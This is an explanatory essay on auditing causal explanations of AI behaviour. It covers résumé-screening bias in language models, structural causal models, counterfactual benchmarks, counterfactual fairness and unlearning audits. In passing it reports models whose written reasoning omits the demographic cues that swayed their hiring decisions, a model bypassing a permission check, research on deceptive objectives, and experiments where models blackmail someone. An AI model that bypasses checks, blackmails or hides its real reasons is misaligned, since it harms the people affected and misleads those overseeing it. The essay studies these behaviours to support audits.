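# Auditing causal explanations of AI behaviour, and whether the audits need expert-built causal models

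## What it means to explain an AI system's behaviour causally

A causal explanation of an AI system's behaviour is a claim about what made the system produce an output, and therefore about what the output would have been if that cause had been different. An auditor tests the claim by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same as far as possible, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The auditor can intervene from outside, by editing the system's input, or from inside, by editing the values it computes along the way. Both methods require a decision about which causes to consider and how they might connect. Human experts have usually made that decision, though some software now tries to make it for them.

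In a job-screening experiment reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the same résumé twice, changing only the name and pronoun. The prompt described a competitive job at Meta and warned against discrimination. The model recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and rejected "Todd Baker (He/him)". In its written reasoning, it cited Baker's outdated résumé format and mostly military and government career. It listed much the same weaknesses for Williams but still recommended her. Decisions flipped like this on 63 résumés, and the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender in any of them.

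The model may have rejected Baker because of his sex. If so, a female name and pronoun on the same résumé should raise the chance of an interview. This held across the study, where every gap between the sexes favoured women. The Williams and Baker pair is weaker evidence, since the names also suggest different races. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same tilt towards women in five models reading Japanese résumés, and explicitly instructing the models to disregard name and gender did not remove it.

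Another possible explanation is that the model had a motive, perhaps to suit the employer by favouring women. The prompt included Meta's public description of its culture, with passages about people from all backgrounds. If those passages prompted the motive, deleting them should shrink the gap. Karvonen and Marks deleted them for Claude 4 Sonnet and two other commercial models, and the gap stayed about the same size. That counts against the motive as stated, but not against a preference that training instilled and that needs no cue from the employer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which concerns deception rather than hiring, sets a demanding standard for such claims by requiring causal evidence that the objective organises the behaviour. The behaviour alone is equally consistent with an objective that somebody put in the prompt.

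An engineer might point instead to something inside the network. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and some directions in the space of those numbers correspond to human concepts. Karvonen and Marks found a gender direction by comparing average activations on male and female examples from a separate, synthetic dataset. They then held the activations at the midpoint along that direction while the model read a résumé. If the bias depends on that direction, the gap should close even though the résumé still includes the name. They made this edit for race and gender together in four models with public weights, and it cut the measured gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. None of the four was the model that rejected Baker. The edit also applied to every layer and word position, so it does not locate the bias at any particular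 one.

The applicant's sex and the internal direction are compatible explanations, since the name may act through the direction, but each predicts the result of a different intervention. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do on an altered input. They apply this test even to claims about what a model believes. For example, a finding that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it not regarded the bypass as legitimate.

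### The basic terms

A structural causal model makes such predictions exact. It is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and noise, which fixes what every intervention would do. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small neural network in this form:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

X is the input, for instance a résumé turned into numbers. H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output, say a score for interviewing the applicant. X comes from outside and the three functions produce everything else. The noise here is zero: the same input under the same intervention always gives the same Y. The causal graph is the diagram of the model, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects:

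X → H1 → H2 → Y

No arrow runs from X straight to Y, because the input reaches the output only through the layers.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. Suppose f1 doubles its input, f2 adds one and f3 triples. An input of 1 then gives H1 = 2, H2 = 3 and Y = 9. Setting H2 to 1 changes Y to 3 but leaves H1 at 2, because effects travel only in the direction of the arrows. Observing H2 = 1 in an undisturbed network, by contrast, would imply that H1 and X were both 0. An auditor can also replace the function that computes a variable, or use activation patching, which copies in a value from another run.

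A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a single case had one thing been different. For the input of 1, Y would have been 3 had H1 been 0. Because the network has no noise, we can confirm this by rerunning it on the same input with H1 set to 0. Counterfactuals about people are harder to evaluate. "Had Baker been a woman" leaves open whether she would have had the same military career, and rerunning the network can't answer that.

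*Position*, a paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) on causal claims in interpretability research, places these questions on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The paper's example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If certain activations predict refusal, that is an association. If setting those activations changes how often the model refuses over a set of prompts, that is an interventional result. A counterfactual question asks what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it actually complied with. Evidence from one rung is not enough to justify claims on the rung above.

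Confounders are a large part of the reason. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them correlate even when neither affects the other. If we add an arrow to the small network so that Y depends on H1 as well as on H2, then H1 drives both H2 and Y, and H2 might predict Y perfectly while contributing nothing to it. Joshi and colleagues point out the same weakness in the refusal example, where an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Setting H2 by hand removes this particular problem, because H1 no longer determines H2.

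A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, as H1 and H2 lie between X and Y. Mediators can also be outside the network. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines hiring pipelines in which one model summarises the résumé and a recruiter or a second model decides from the summary. The candidate's name acted mainly through the evaluative wording of the summaries, which made the decisions less stable. The total effect of the name on the decision includes all paths, including this one, while the direct effect excludes paths through the mediators one has specified.

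### Known wiring, unknown variables

Epidemiologists and economists seldom know the causal graph of the system they study, and often they cannot intervene on it. Researchers studying a neural network seem to face neither difficulty. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) both treat the network's computation graph, the record of which operation feeds which, as a ready-made causal graph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers observe a network without measurement error, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can intervene at any point to arbitrary precision. All this requires access to the weights, which an outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial model does not have.

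But the causal graph given by a network's architecture is too detailed to explain its behaviour usefully. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to all the neurons downstream, and so only reproduce the architecture. Even GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, has about 124 million parameters. A full account of its arithmetic would be a true causal explanation of any output, but it would not help a rejected applicant understand a decision.

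The useful variables are things like perceived sex or relevant experience, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call features. They stress that features are generally not neurons or parameters. Researchers have to posit features and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. This shifts the need for expertise from drawing the causal connections to proposing the variables, which a person or a program must do. Software is limited here too because, as Joshi and colleagues note, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, the data cannot show whether a model treats them separately.

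### Three graphs under one name

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "the causal graph of a language model".

In a component graph, each node is a part of the network, such as a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words), or a direction like the gender direction above. The graph usually includes only the parts thought to mediate one behaviour. Researchers test the graph by intervening inside the network.

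A causal graph of a text's origins runs from concepts to the text to the model's prediction. The concepts are facts about the world that shaped the text. For example, an applicant's sex influences the name on a résumé and may influence the career it describes. Researchers usually assume this graph in advance, often relying on a domain expert, and use it to estimate how much a concept affects the prediction.

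A graph of how the model reads a text starts in the opposite direction, going from the text to perceived concepts to the prediction. Its nodes are concepts as the model represents them, correctly or not. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues try to recover both the concepts and the arrows automatically, since neither is available in advance.

The last two are easy to confuse because their nodes often carry the same labels. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black university such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black universities. If a white applicant went to Howard, the race node is "white" in the graph of the text's origins but may well be "Black" in the graph of the model's reading, and the second value is the one that could affect the decision.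 Karvonen and Marks concede that a college also signals prestige and region. Their best evidence for race was that neutralising a race direction inside the models, learned from other data, reduced the gap.

The distinction matters for deciding who must supply what. A recruiter may know very well how sex, schooling and career history are related among applicants, and so understand how résumés come about, without knowing which concepts a model extracts from them or how it combines those concepts.

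### The steps of an audit

1. State the claim so that someone could measure it. "The model is sexist" will not do; "a female name and pronoun raise the rate at which this model recommends an interview" will. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of AI misalignment, has a useful checklist. It asks for a definition in one to three sentences, a rule for what counts as success or failure, and two to five rival explanations of the same behaviour. It also advises against words of intent without causal evidence from inside the model.

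2. Name the estimand, the exact quantity the claim is about. Asiaee writes it as an average, θ = E[score(X, I)], over a stated distribution of inputs X and a stated distribution of interventions I. In the hiring study the inputs were 111 information-technology résumés within a given prompt, and the interventions were swaps of demographic signals. Both choices matter. When Karvonen and Marks added company details to the prompt, the racial gap in the model Mistral Small 24B went from 2 to 11 percentage points. Asiaee compared a network with a pruned version of itself by swapping internal values between runs. The two agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is the real one. They answer different questions.

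3. Choose interventions on which the rival explanations disagree, and change as little else as possible. To test sex, the two names should suggest the same race. To test the diversity motive, the names should stay as they are while the employer's text changes.

4. Compare prediction with outcome. The auditor should fix the prediction beforehand, since almost any result can be made to fit a motive afterwards. A successful prediction favours an explanation only over rivals that predicted something else.

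5. Report the uncertainty. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest bound Asiaee gives requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs for a margin of ±ε at confidence 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore takes 738 runs, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. The guarantee lapses if the auditor watches the results come in and stops at a favourable moment. For that way of working Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, running intervals that stay valid however often one looks. An auditor who scans many components and reports the best one has to correct for the search as well.

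Estimation concerns how precisely a finite number of runs measures the estimand, and more runs improve that precision. Identification concerns whether the evidence and the stated assumptions determine a single answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want every paper with a causal claim to disclose those assumptions. More runs don't help with identification. For example, swapping the name Tamika Williams for Todd Baker changes both the implied sex and the implied race, so even a million swaps would not separate their effects.

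## Measuring what a concept in the input does to the output

The simplest audit requires only the ability to send text to a model and read its answer. The auditor rewrites an input so that one concept in it changes, such as an applicant's sex, and compares the two outputs. Karvonen and Marks did this with names and pronouns on résumés. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) gives the average change a formal definition, originally for programs that label images:

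CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

X is the input, f(X) is the model's output, and C is the concept, which changes from c to c′. The "do" marks an intervention, so the first term is the average output if somebody set C to c′ in every text. Comparing the average scores of real male and female applicants would not measure this effect, because their careers differ too.

To explain one decision, the auditor needs the effect in a single case:

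ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x)

Here x is the actual text, and ε, which stays fixed, stands for everything else that shaped it, such as the writer's style. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses single-case effects to check the reasons a model gives, because those reasons are about one particular question.

Suppose a model gives three male applicants, each with two years' experience, these chances of an interview:

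| Applicant | Original | Edited to female | Edited to ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The single-case effects of sex are 0.10, 0 and 0.20, which average 0.10. The effects of experience are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.20. Experience matters more on average, but sex matters more for applicant C.

### Scoring an explanation

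Nobody knows exactly how Todd Baker's application would have read had he been a woman, so an auditor can't measure the effect of gender directly. Explanation methods instead estimate it from sources such as other people's applications, a language model's rewrite, or the network's activations. A benchmark supplies reference effects for scoring those estimates.

A method might give the same estimates for every applicant, 0.05 for sex and 0.25 for experience. Its error distance, the average gap between estimate and reference, would be about 0.083. Its order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which it ranks two concepts in the same order as the reference effects. It ranks experience above sex for every applicant, which is right for A and B but wrong for C, so it scores two thirds. Multiplying all its estimates by ten would greatly increase the error distance but leave the order-faithfulness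 unchanged, so order-faithfulness also suits methods whose importance scores have an arbitrary scale.

Most real classifiers output a probability for each of several labels, so an effect is a list of changes, one for each label. The usual benchmarks measure the distance between two such lists by direction only, by size only, and by both. Measuring order-faithfulness means subtracting one concept's list from another's, doing the same with the estimated lists, and counting the labels on which the two differences have the same sign.

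*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) proposes order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for any explanation: it must correctly rank which concepts have larger effects. The paper proves that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, while any method that uses only observed data can fail. Its counterexample adds a hidden common cause that leaves the observed texts unchanged but reverses which of two concepts has the larger effect. A method that uses only those texts gives the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in one. The guarantee for approximate counterfactuals relies on the expected prediction on an approximate counterfactual being equal to the prediction under a real intervention, so it does not cover a rewriting tool that breaks this equality.

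### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) obtained their reference effects by having crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that the verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, negative or absent. For example, a worker might change "rude" to "friendly" in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". The result was 15,089 texts, each labelled by five workers, and 99% of the edits had a majority label that matched the goal.

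When a review's verdict on the food changed from bad to good, the rating predicted by a small language model trained to predict star ratings rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. The same change in the verdict on service had too large an effect on the model's predictions, which rose by 1.42 stars while human ratings rose by 0.98. Most of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did worse than a crude baseline, which found another real review with the desired combination of verdicts and used the model's output for that review.

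Finding a similar existing text in this way is called matching. Gat and colleagues compared it with having a language model rewrite the review. Rewriting was clearly more accurate, with errors of 0.28 to 0.32, against 0.52 for the best matching method. But these errors were measured against effects estimated from human edits, which are themselves guesses about what the diner would have written after a different meal.

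### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the guess by writing the structural causal model that produces the text. In their CV dataset, one equation sets an applicant's education:

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise), limited to the range 0 to 3

Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), race from 0 to 3 and age group from 0 to 2, and gender is 0 for female and 1 for male. For a Hispanic woman (race 1) in the middle age group (1), with noise of 0.35, the sum is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To make her a man, the program keeps the same noise and changes only the gender. The sum becomes 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's. The program then uses further equations to work out the effect of the new degree on work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering, certificates and finally the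 applicant's quality rating.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes a personal statement from each list of values. Both times it is given the same persona (a few facts about the applicant) and template (an outline taken from a real text), but not the causal graph. The reference effect is the difference between the audited model's outputs on the two statements. It is a total effect because the man and the woman in the example also have different degrees.

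The other two datasets work similarly. One contains interviews between nurses and a human-resources officer, and a model predicts whether each nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The other contains medical forum posts in which patients describe their symptoms, and a model predicts whether they have migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The arrows in its causal graph run from the disease to the symptoms. The test sets contain 1,317 pairs of interviews, 932 pairs of forum posts and 998 pairs of CVs, and the texts average 310 to 350 words.

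Toker and colleagues explained five models, all from 2024 or earlier. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts per dataset, and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o with only a prompt. They tested eight explanation methods. Five of these were forms of matching, which differed in how they judged similarity. For rewriting they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. Concept erasure removes a concept from the activations and compares the predictions before and after. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, assigns each concept a share of the credit for a model's predictions across a whole dataset, so it has no single-case scores. The others scored as follows, averaged over datasets and models:

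| Method | Error distance (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the outcome label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pre-trained encoder without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
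| Concept erasure (disease data and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winning method uses an encoder, a network trained here to predict the dataset's outcome label, to convert each text to a list of numbers. It then matches each text to the nearest texts that have the new concept value. Its lead varies a lot. When the explained model was DeBERTa, the method's error was 0.16, perhaps because the encoder is also a DeBERTa trained on the same label, so the two treat the same texts as similar. For GPT-4o the method's error was 0.48, and the next best method's was 0.52. The test closest to an audit of a commercial hiring tool was GPT-4o on CVs. There, rewriting had a smaller error than matching (0.43 against 0.50), although matching still ranked the concepts slightly better.

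Rankings over a whole dataset could also miss an influential concept. The three concepts with the largest reference effects on GPT-4o's CV ratings were work experience, education and race. The winning matching method listed age instead of race, and rewriting listed socioeconomic status instead, so an auditor relying on either list would have missed the effect of race.

Toker and colleagues argue that rewriting did so well on CEBaB's restaurant reviews because the benchmark rewarded similarity to human edits, and people and language models both edit by changing as few words as possible. Rewriting did badly on their own data, where a change of gender may require a change of degree and Gemini had to guess when. Matching had an advantage there because its candidate texts came from the same equations as the reference. The result counts against using rewriting to estimate total effects. It is less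 damaging to an audit like Karvonen and Marks's, which measures the effect of a name while the rest of the résumé stays the same and therefore needs only a minimal edit.

### Does GPT-4o ignore demographics?

The paired texts also show how strongly a model reacts to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the label probabilities and average the totals over cases. On CVs, GPT-4o scored 0.21 for gender, 0.42 for race and 0.36 for age. In the equations, the same interventions move the quality rating by 0.37, 0.64 and 0.91 respectively. Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers train them to be.

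That reading has some support, because GPT-4o reacted weakly even though the prompt told it to use demographic as well as professional information. But GPT-4o was the only proprietary model among the five explained, and in the nurse interviews race affected its output more than it did in the equations (0.72 against 0.48). GPT-4o was also insensitive to things no developer would train it to ignore, such as certificates (0.23 against 0.60) and volunteering (0.25 against 0.59). A simpler explanation for much of this is that nobody trained GPT-4o on these texts, so it could not have learned the effects in the equations. Llama, whose weights are public, scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, demographic or not.

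The scores also don't measure bias, because the gender figure includes any change of degree and absolute values don't show who benefits. A low score under one prompt doesn't rule out bias under another. Karvonen and Marks found that company details in the prompt were enough to widen a racial gap.

For the three trained models, the equations are a fairer standard. In the nurse interviews, gender had an effect of 1.31 on Qwen's output, close to the true value of 1.27. On CVs, Qwen labelled only 49% of applicants correctly, and education had far too little effect on its output (0.80 against a true value of 1.36).

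### Where rewritten text misleads

An edit can change more than its target. Toker and colleagues give an example in which an edit to a digital marketer's statement changes her socioeconomic status from low to medium and keeps every other listed concept the same. The new version also mentions boosting brand visibility and leading teams, so if a model rates her higher, those achievements may be the cause. An edited text can also fail to express the intended concept values clearly. Human annotators could find or infer only 85% of them in the CV texts, against 98% in the nurse interviews and 100% in the medical posts.

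Even a clean edit has to put the concept into words, and the choice of words also affects the output. A form might state "patient gender: female", while a letter might just use "she". *Compared to What?* (2026) connects this to a known problem in causal inference, where a treatment comes in several versions. Unless all versions have the same effect, "the effect of gender" has no single value. An auditor can specify one wording, try many wordings and check that the effect is stable, or define an average over them. The paper checks whether the effect is larger than a harmless rewording would produce. If rewording alone typically moved the scores in the example above by 0.08, an effect of 0.10 for sex would mean little. This check matters most for scores built from absolute values, because random shifts up and down then add up instead of cancelling. Llama's near-identical scores for all seven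 concepts could be mostly such noise.

*RATE* (2024) audits reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, and is designed to allow for imperfect rewrites. A language model rewrites a text to change an attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back, and the auditor compares the two rewrites with each other. Both contain the rewriter's habits, such as a more polished style, so those should cancel out, but only if the rewriter leaves the same traces when changing the attribute and when changing it back.

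An edit that reads unnaturally can hide a real effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports on edits to a model's written reasoning, rather than its input, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from other models changed the blackmail rate little. Replacement sentences that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. The sentences from outside the model often clashed with the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. A clumsy edit to a résumé may likewise show no effect when one exists.

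Random decoding also causes trouble, because language models usually choose each word partly by chance, and two texts generated from nearly the same instructions may tell different stories. Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o to always choose the most likely next word and assume that this makes it exactly repeatable. The setting also made the texts generic and repetitive, so they added the personas and templates. If the audited model is random as well, one pair of outputs can differ by chance. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes counterfactuals for such models. The simplest, which anyone with access to the model can use, is to run the altered prompt and treat the whole distribution of outputs as the answer. For the résumés, that means running both many times and comparing the interview rates.

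Finally, the reference effects in LIBERTy hold only for its synthetic texts. GPT-4o wrote these texts and also judged them as one of the five explained models. Toker and colleagues reply that the equations need not be realistic, because a good explanation describes the model, not the world. This is a fair defence of the scores, but it does not show that the same methods would score best on human-written résumés. The reversal between the two benchmarks is a reason to doubt that they would.

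### What people still had to write

Toker and colleagues chose the concepts and their possible values, drew the arrows, set the coefficients and the noise, and wrote the prompts. They adapted the nurse graph from a published study of workplace violence and based the other two on medical knowledge and labour statistics. Gemini produced the templates and personas, and GPT-4o wrote the texts.

The choices people made in building the causal model determine the reference effects. Gender influences the quality rating in the CV data only through education, so deleting one arrow from the causal graph would have reduced its true effect to zero. Coding race from 0 to 3 also means that, other things equal, Asian applicants get the most education on average, followed by white, Hispanic and Black applicants. Another expert could object to either choice.

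The best explanation method, a form of matching, needed much less. Somebody had to name the concept, label some examples and supply a pool of texts, without drawing a causal graph. The rewriting prompt required somebody to list which concepts may change along with the target and which must stay fixed. An auditor could run the matching method on a new hiring model without a causal graph, but would have no reference effects to check the answers against.

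## What an expert-drawn causal graph adds, and how it is checked

Some audit questions depend on how facts about people affect one another, and a model's outputs alone cannot settle that. Suppose a hiring model computes

score = 0.2 × group + 0.5 × schooling

where group is 1 for members of an ethnic group and 0 for everyone else. In the applicants' records, members average 0.4 units more schooling than non-members. To find the direct effect of group, an auditor changes that entry from 0 to 1, leaves schooling alone and runs the model again. The score rises by 0.2, and the auditor has needed no causal graph.

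The total effect also includes any effect membership has on the score through schooling. If membership raises schooling by 0.4 units, the total effect is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But the difference in schooling could instead arise because people born in one region are more likely both to belong to the group and to attend good schools. Birthplace is then a common cause of membership and schooling, so changing a person's membership would not change their schooling, and the total effect is only 0.2. Records that omit birthplace look the same in both cases, with members having 0.4 units more schooling and scoring 0.4 higher.

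Now suppose the company deletes group from the formula, so that the score is just 0.5 × schooling.

| Effect of group on the score | If group raises schooling | If birthplace affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Original model, total | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Group deleted, direct | 0 | 0 |
| Group deleted, total | 0.2 | 0 |

An auditor who allows no total effect of group would fail the edited model if group raises schooling, but pass it if birthplace explains the gap in schooling. Someone therefore has to decide which graph is right before the auditor can reach a verdict.

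### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turn this kind of audit into a definition. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute (such as race), and X is everything else on record. The arrow marks an intervention that sets A to a value. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual values are X = x and A = a.

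Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose a non-member has 3 units of schooling and schooling = 0.4 × group + U, where U stands for everything else that shaped this person's education. We first infer from the record that U is 3, because group is 0 for a non-member. We then set group to 1. Finally, we recompute everything downstream, so schooling becomes 3.4 and the original model's score rises from 1.5 to 1.9, which makes the model unfair to this applicant by 0.4.

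Leaving the protected attribute out of a model can make it unfair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone therefore overcharges members of that race. If the insurer uses both colour and race in a linear model, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race. The remainder reflects aggressiveness, so the price is fair.

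A simple way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may not be any. When Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for law students, using a survey of 21,790 of them, they judged that race and sex had influenced every recorded grade and test score. So they posited a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and estimated it from those scores. Predicting from this estimate gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 when using all the recorded variables. To test whether ordinary predictors were unfair, they simulated counterfactual students from their causal graph, so an error in the graph would have carried over into their conclusion.

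Even a correct graph may not be enough, because a counterfactual also depends on the equations relating the graph's variables. Kusner and colleagues point out that even after experiments on every variable, infinitely many sets of equations would fit the results. For example, if half of each group earns a degree, group membership might make no difference to anyone, or switching groups might reverse the outcome for every person. In both cases, an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would find a 50% rate in each group.

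### When experts disagree

Experts may also have to say which effects are acceptable. Under path-specific fairness, the protected attribute may affect the decision along some paths but not others. The unfair effect in the original hiring model is 0.2 if an employer may legitimately reward schooling regardless of how people came by it, but 0.4 if the schooling gap is itself an injustice that the employer should not pass on. Both figures can come from the same graph, so better data would not resolve the disagreement.

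*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, which affects hours of study and so graduation. One expert may add a direct arrow from race to study, or from the job to graduation. Another may dispute how much of a student's study time reflects hidden motivation. A strict meritocrat may insist on counting the hours a student actually studied, and so block the path through study.

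They solve this by training one model that is approximately fair under every expert's causal model. Changing the protected attribute may move the prediction by at most a margin ε or, where the causal model includes chance, the change may exceed ε only with a small probability δ. The hiring score, a × group + b × schooling, shows why they need the margin. Exact fairness requires a + 0.4b = 0 if group raises schooling, and a = 0 if birthplace explains the gap. Only a = b = 0 satisfies both, which gives every applicant the same score. With a margin of 0.1, b can stay at 0.5 if a = −0.1. The total effect of group is then 0.1 under the first graph and −0.1 under the second. As the list of causal models grows, exact fairness in all of them eventually leaves only constant predictions.

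The work was published at the NeurIPS conference, where a reviewer objected that it still needs a finite list of fully specified causal models, and asked where the list would come from. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) also starts from such a list, and merges the experts' models using a formal procedure for combining judgements. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério et al., 2026) generates the list by running causal discovery software repeatedly on resampled data. Experts only rule some arrows in or out, and the audit reports how much its fairness scores vary across the resulting graphs. This reduces the experts' work, but the method assumes there are no hidden variables, so in the hiring example it would leave out an unrecorded birthplace.

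### Auditing whether a model has forgotten a feature

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular information from a trained model, ideally without retraining it. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a model has unlearned a feature, using only the model's predictions. In the paper's example, a lender's policy no longer permits using a customer's precise location. Even if the lender retrains its model without the location column, the model still receives commute distance, which depends on location, so a customer who moved house could still get a different prediction.

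CAFÉ takes a causal graph from the auditor and uses data to estimate how each variable downstream of the feature depends on its direct causes. For each person in the test set, it sets the feature to two values, recomputes the downstream variables and queries the model on both versions. As in the schooling calculation above, it keeps the part of each value that the direct causes do not explain. The remaining influence is the average size of the change in prediction:

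I = average of |M(x₁) − M(x₀)|

M is the model, and x₀ and x₁ are the two versions of one person's record. The absolute value prevents a rise for one person from cancelling a fall for another, but effects along different paths can still cancel within one person. In a test that Mazhar and Galhotra constructed, two paths carried effects of +0.53 and −0.50, so the total was tiny even though the model relied heavily on the feature. CAFÉ can therefore also recompute the effect along one path at a time.

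CAFÉ was first tested on two published causal networks, for which the true effects could be calculated. Retraining without the feature's column left 84% of the feature's influence in one network and 93% in the other. Checks that altered only that column measured zero influence for every retrained model. CAFÉ flagged all 120 models that the feature still influenced and none of the 30 that it didn't. In these tests CAFÉ had the correct causal graph, which few auditors will have.

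Adult, a dataset of census records, has no known correct graph. Mazhar and Galhotra trained models to predict income and gave CAFÉ only an ordering of the variables in five tiers: demographics, education, family status, employment, and working hours and capital. They expanded this into a graph in which every variable may affect every later one. When they retrained the models without the sex column, CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained. When they removed education instead, it estimated that 32% of education's influence remained. Much of the remaining influence of sex passed through a column recording family relationships, whose entries include "husband" and "wife".

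Much of the influence of sex plausibly survived, since "husband" and "wife" all but state a person's sex. The exact figure is less certain, because the Adult dataset has no reference effects to compare it with. CAFÉ also necessarily reported zero for the clean models, because they used neither the feature nor anything later in the ordering. Deleting up to a fifth of the graph's arrows at random changed the size of the estimates but not which models CAFÉ flagged.

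Mazhar and Galhotra give several reasons for having an expert declare the causal graph instead of using software to discover it. Predictions and observational data cannot separate influence from association without causal assumptions, and a declared graph lets others see and dispute those assumptions. Simpler checks also rely on assumptions. Changing only the feature's column assumes that nothing lies downstream of the feature, while comparing average scores between groups assumes that every association is influence. The graph need only cover the variables downstream of the feature and their direct causes. When a company computes one of these variables itself, such as commute distance, its code shows which variables determine it. Causal discovery has produced unstable graphs on software data.

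An unnecessary arrow usually causes a false alarm. When Mazhar and Galhotra added a false arrow from the feature to a variable that a clean model used, CAFÉ flagged 93% of the clean models in one network and 80% in the other. They recommend including doubtful arrows and, if one causes an alarm, testing it against the data, but this test cannot detect an arrow drawn backwards.

A missing arrow is more dangerous because, as the CAFÉ paper acknowledges, the method does not test causal paths that are absent from the graph. In the paper's experiments, deleting the arrow from the feature to its most influential direct effect caused no missed detections, but only because other paths still carried some of the influence. If the lender's auditor forgot the arrow from location to commute distance and drew no other arrow from location, CAFÉ would report zero.

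They leave extending the method to language models as an open question. An auditor would have to specify which other parts of a text should change when a concept is edited. The same problem arose when the rewriting model rewrote Toker and colleagues' synthetic CVs.

### How data can refute a graph

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph can imply something that data could contradict. Suppose an expert draws group → schooling → experience, with no arrow directly from group to experience. Among applicants with equal schooling, knowing an applicant's group should then not help predict their experience, a property called conditional independence. If members of the group have more experience than non-members with the same schooling, the graph may be missing an arrow or a common cause.

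In practice, good graphs fail many such tests. Datasets usually leave out some common causes of the recorded variables, and no general-purpose test of conditional independence keeps its false-alarm rate at the stated level for all kinds of data. So if a graph fails 20% of its tests, an auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the result is bad.

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) compares the expert's graph with a baseline of randomly labelled ones. The software keeps the graph's shape but shuffles the variable names among its nodes many times. Each shuffled graph implies as many independences as the original, and the software counts how many of them the data violate. It reports the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the expert's. If the share is above 5%, say, the expert's graph is not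 clearly better than random labelling, and the test rejects it.

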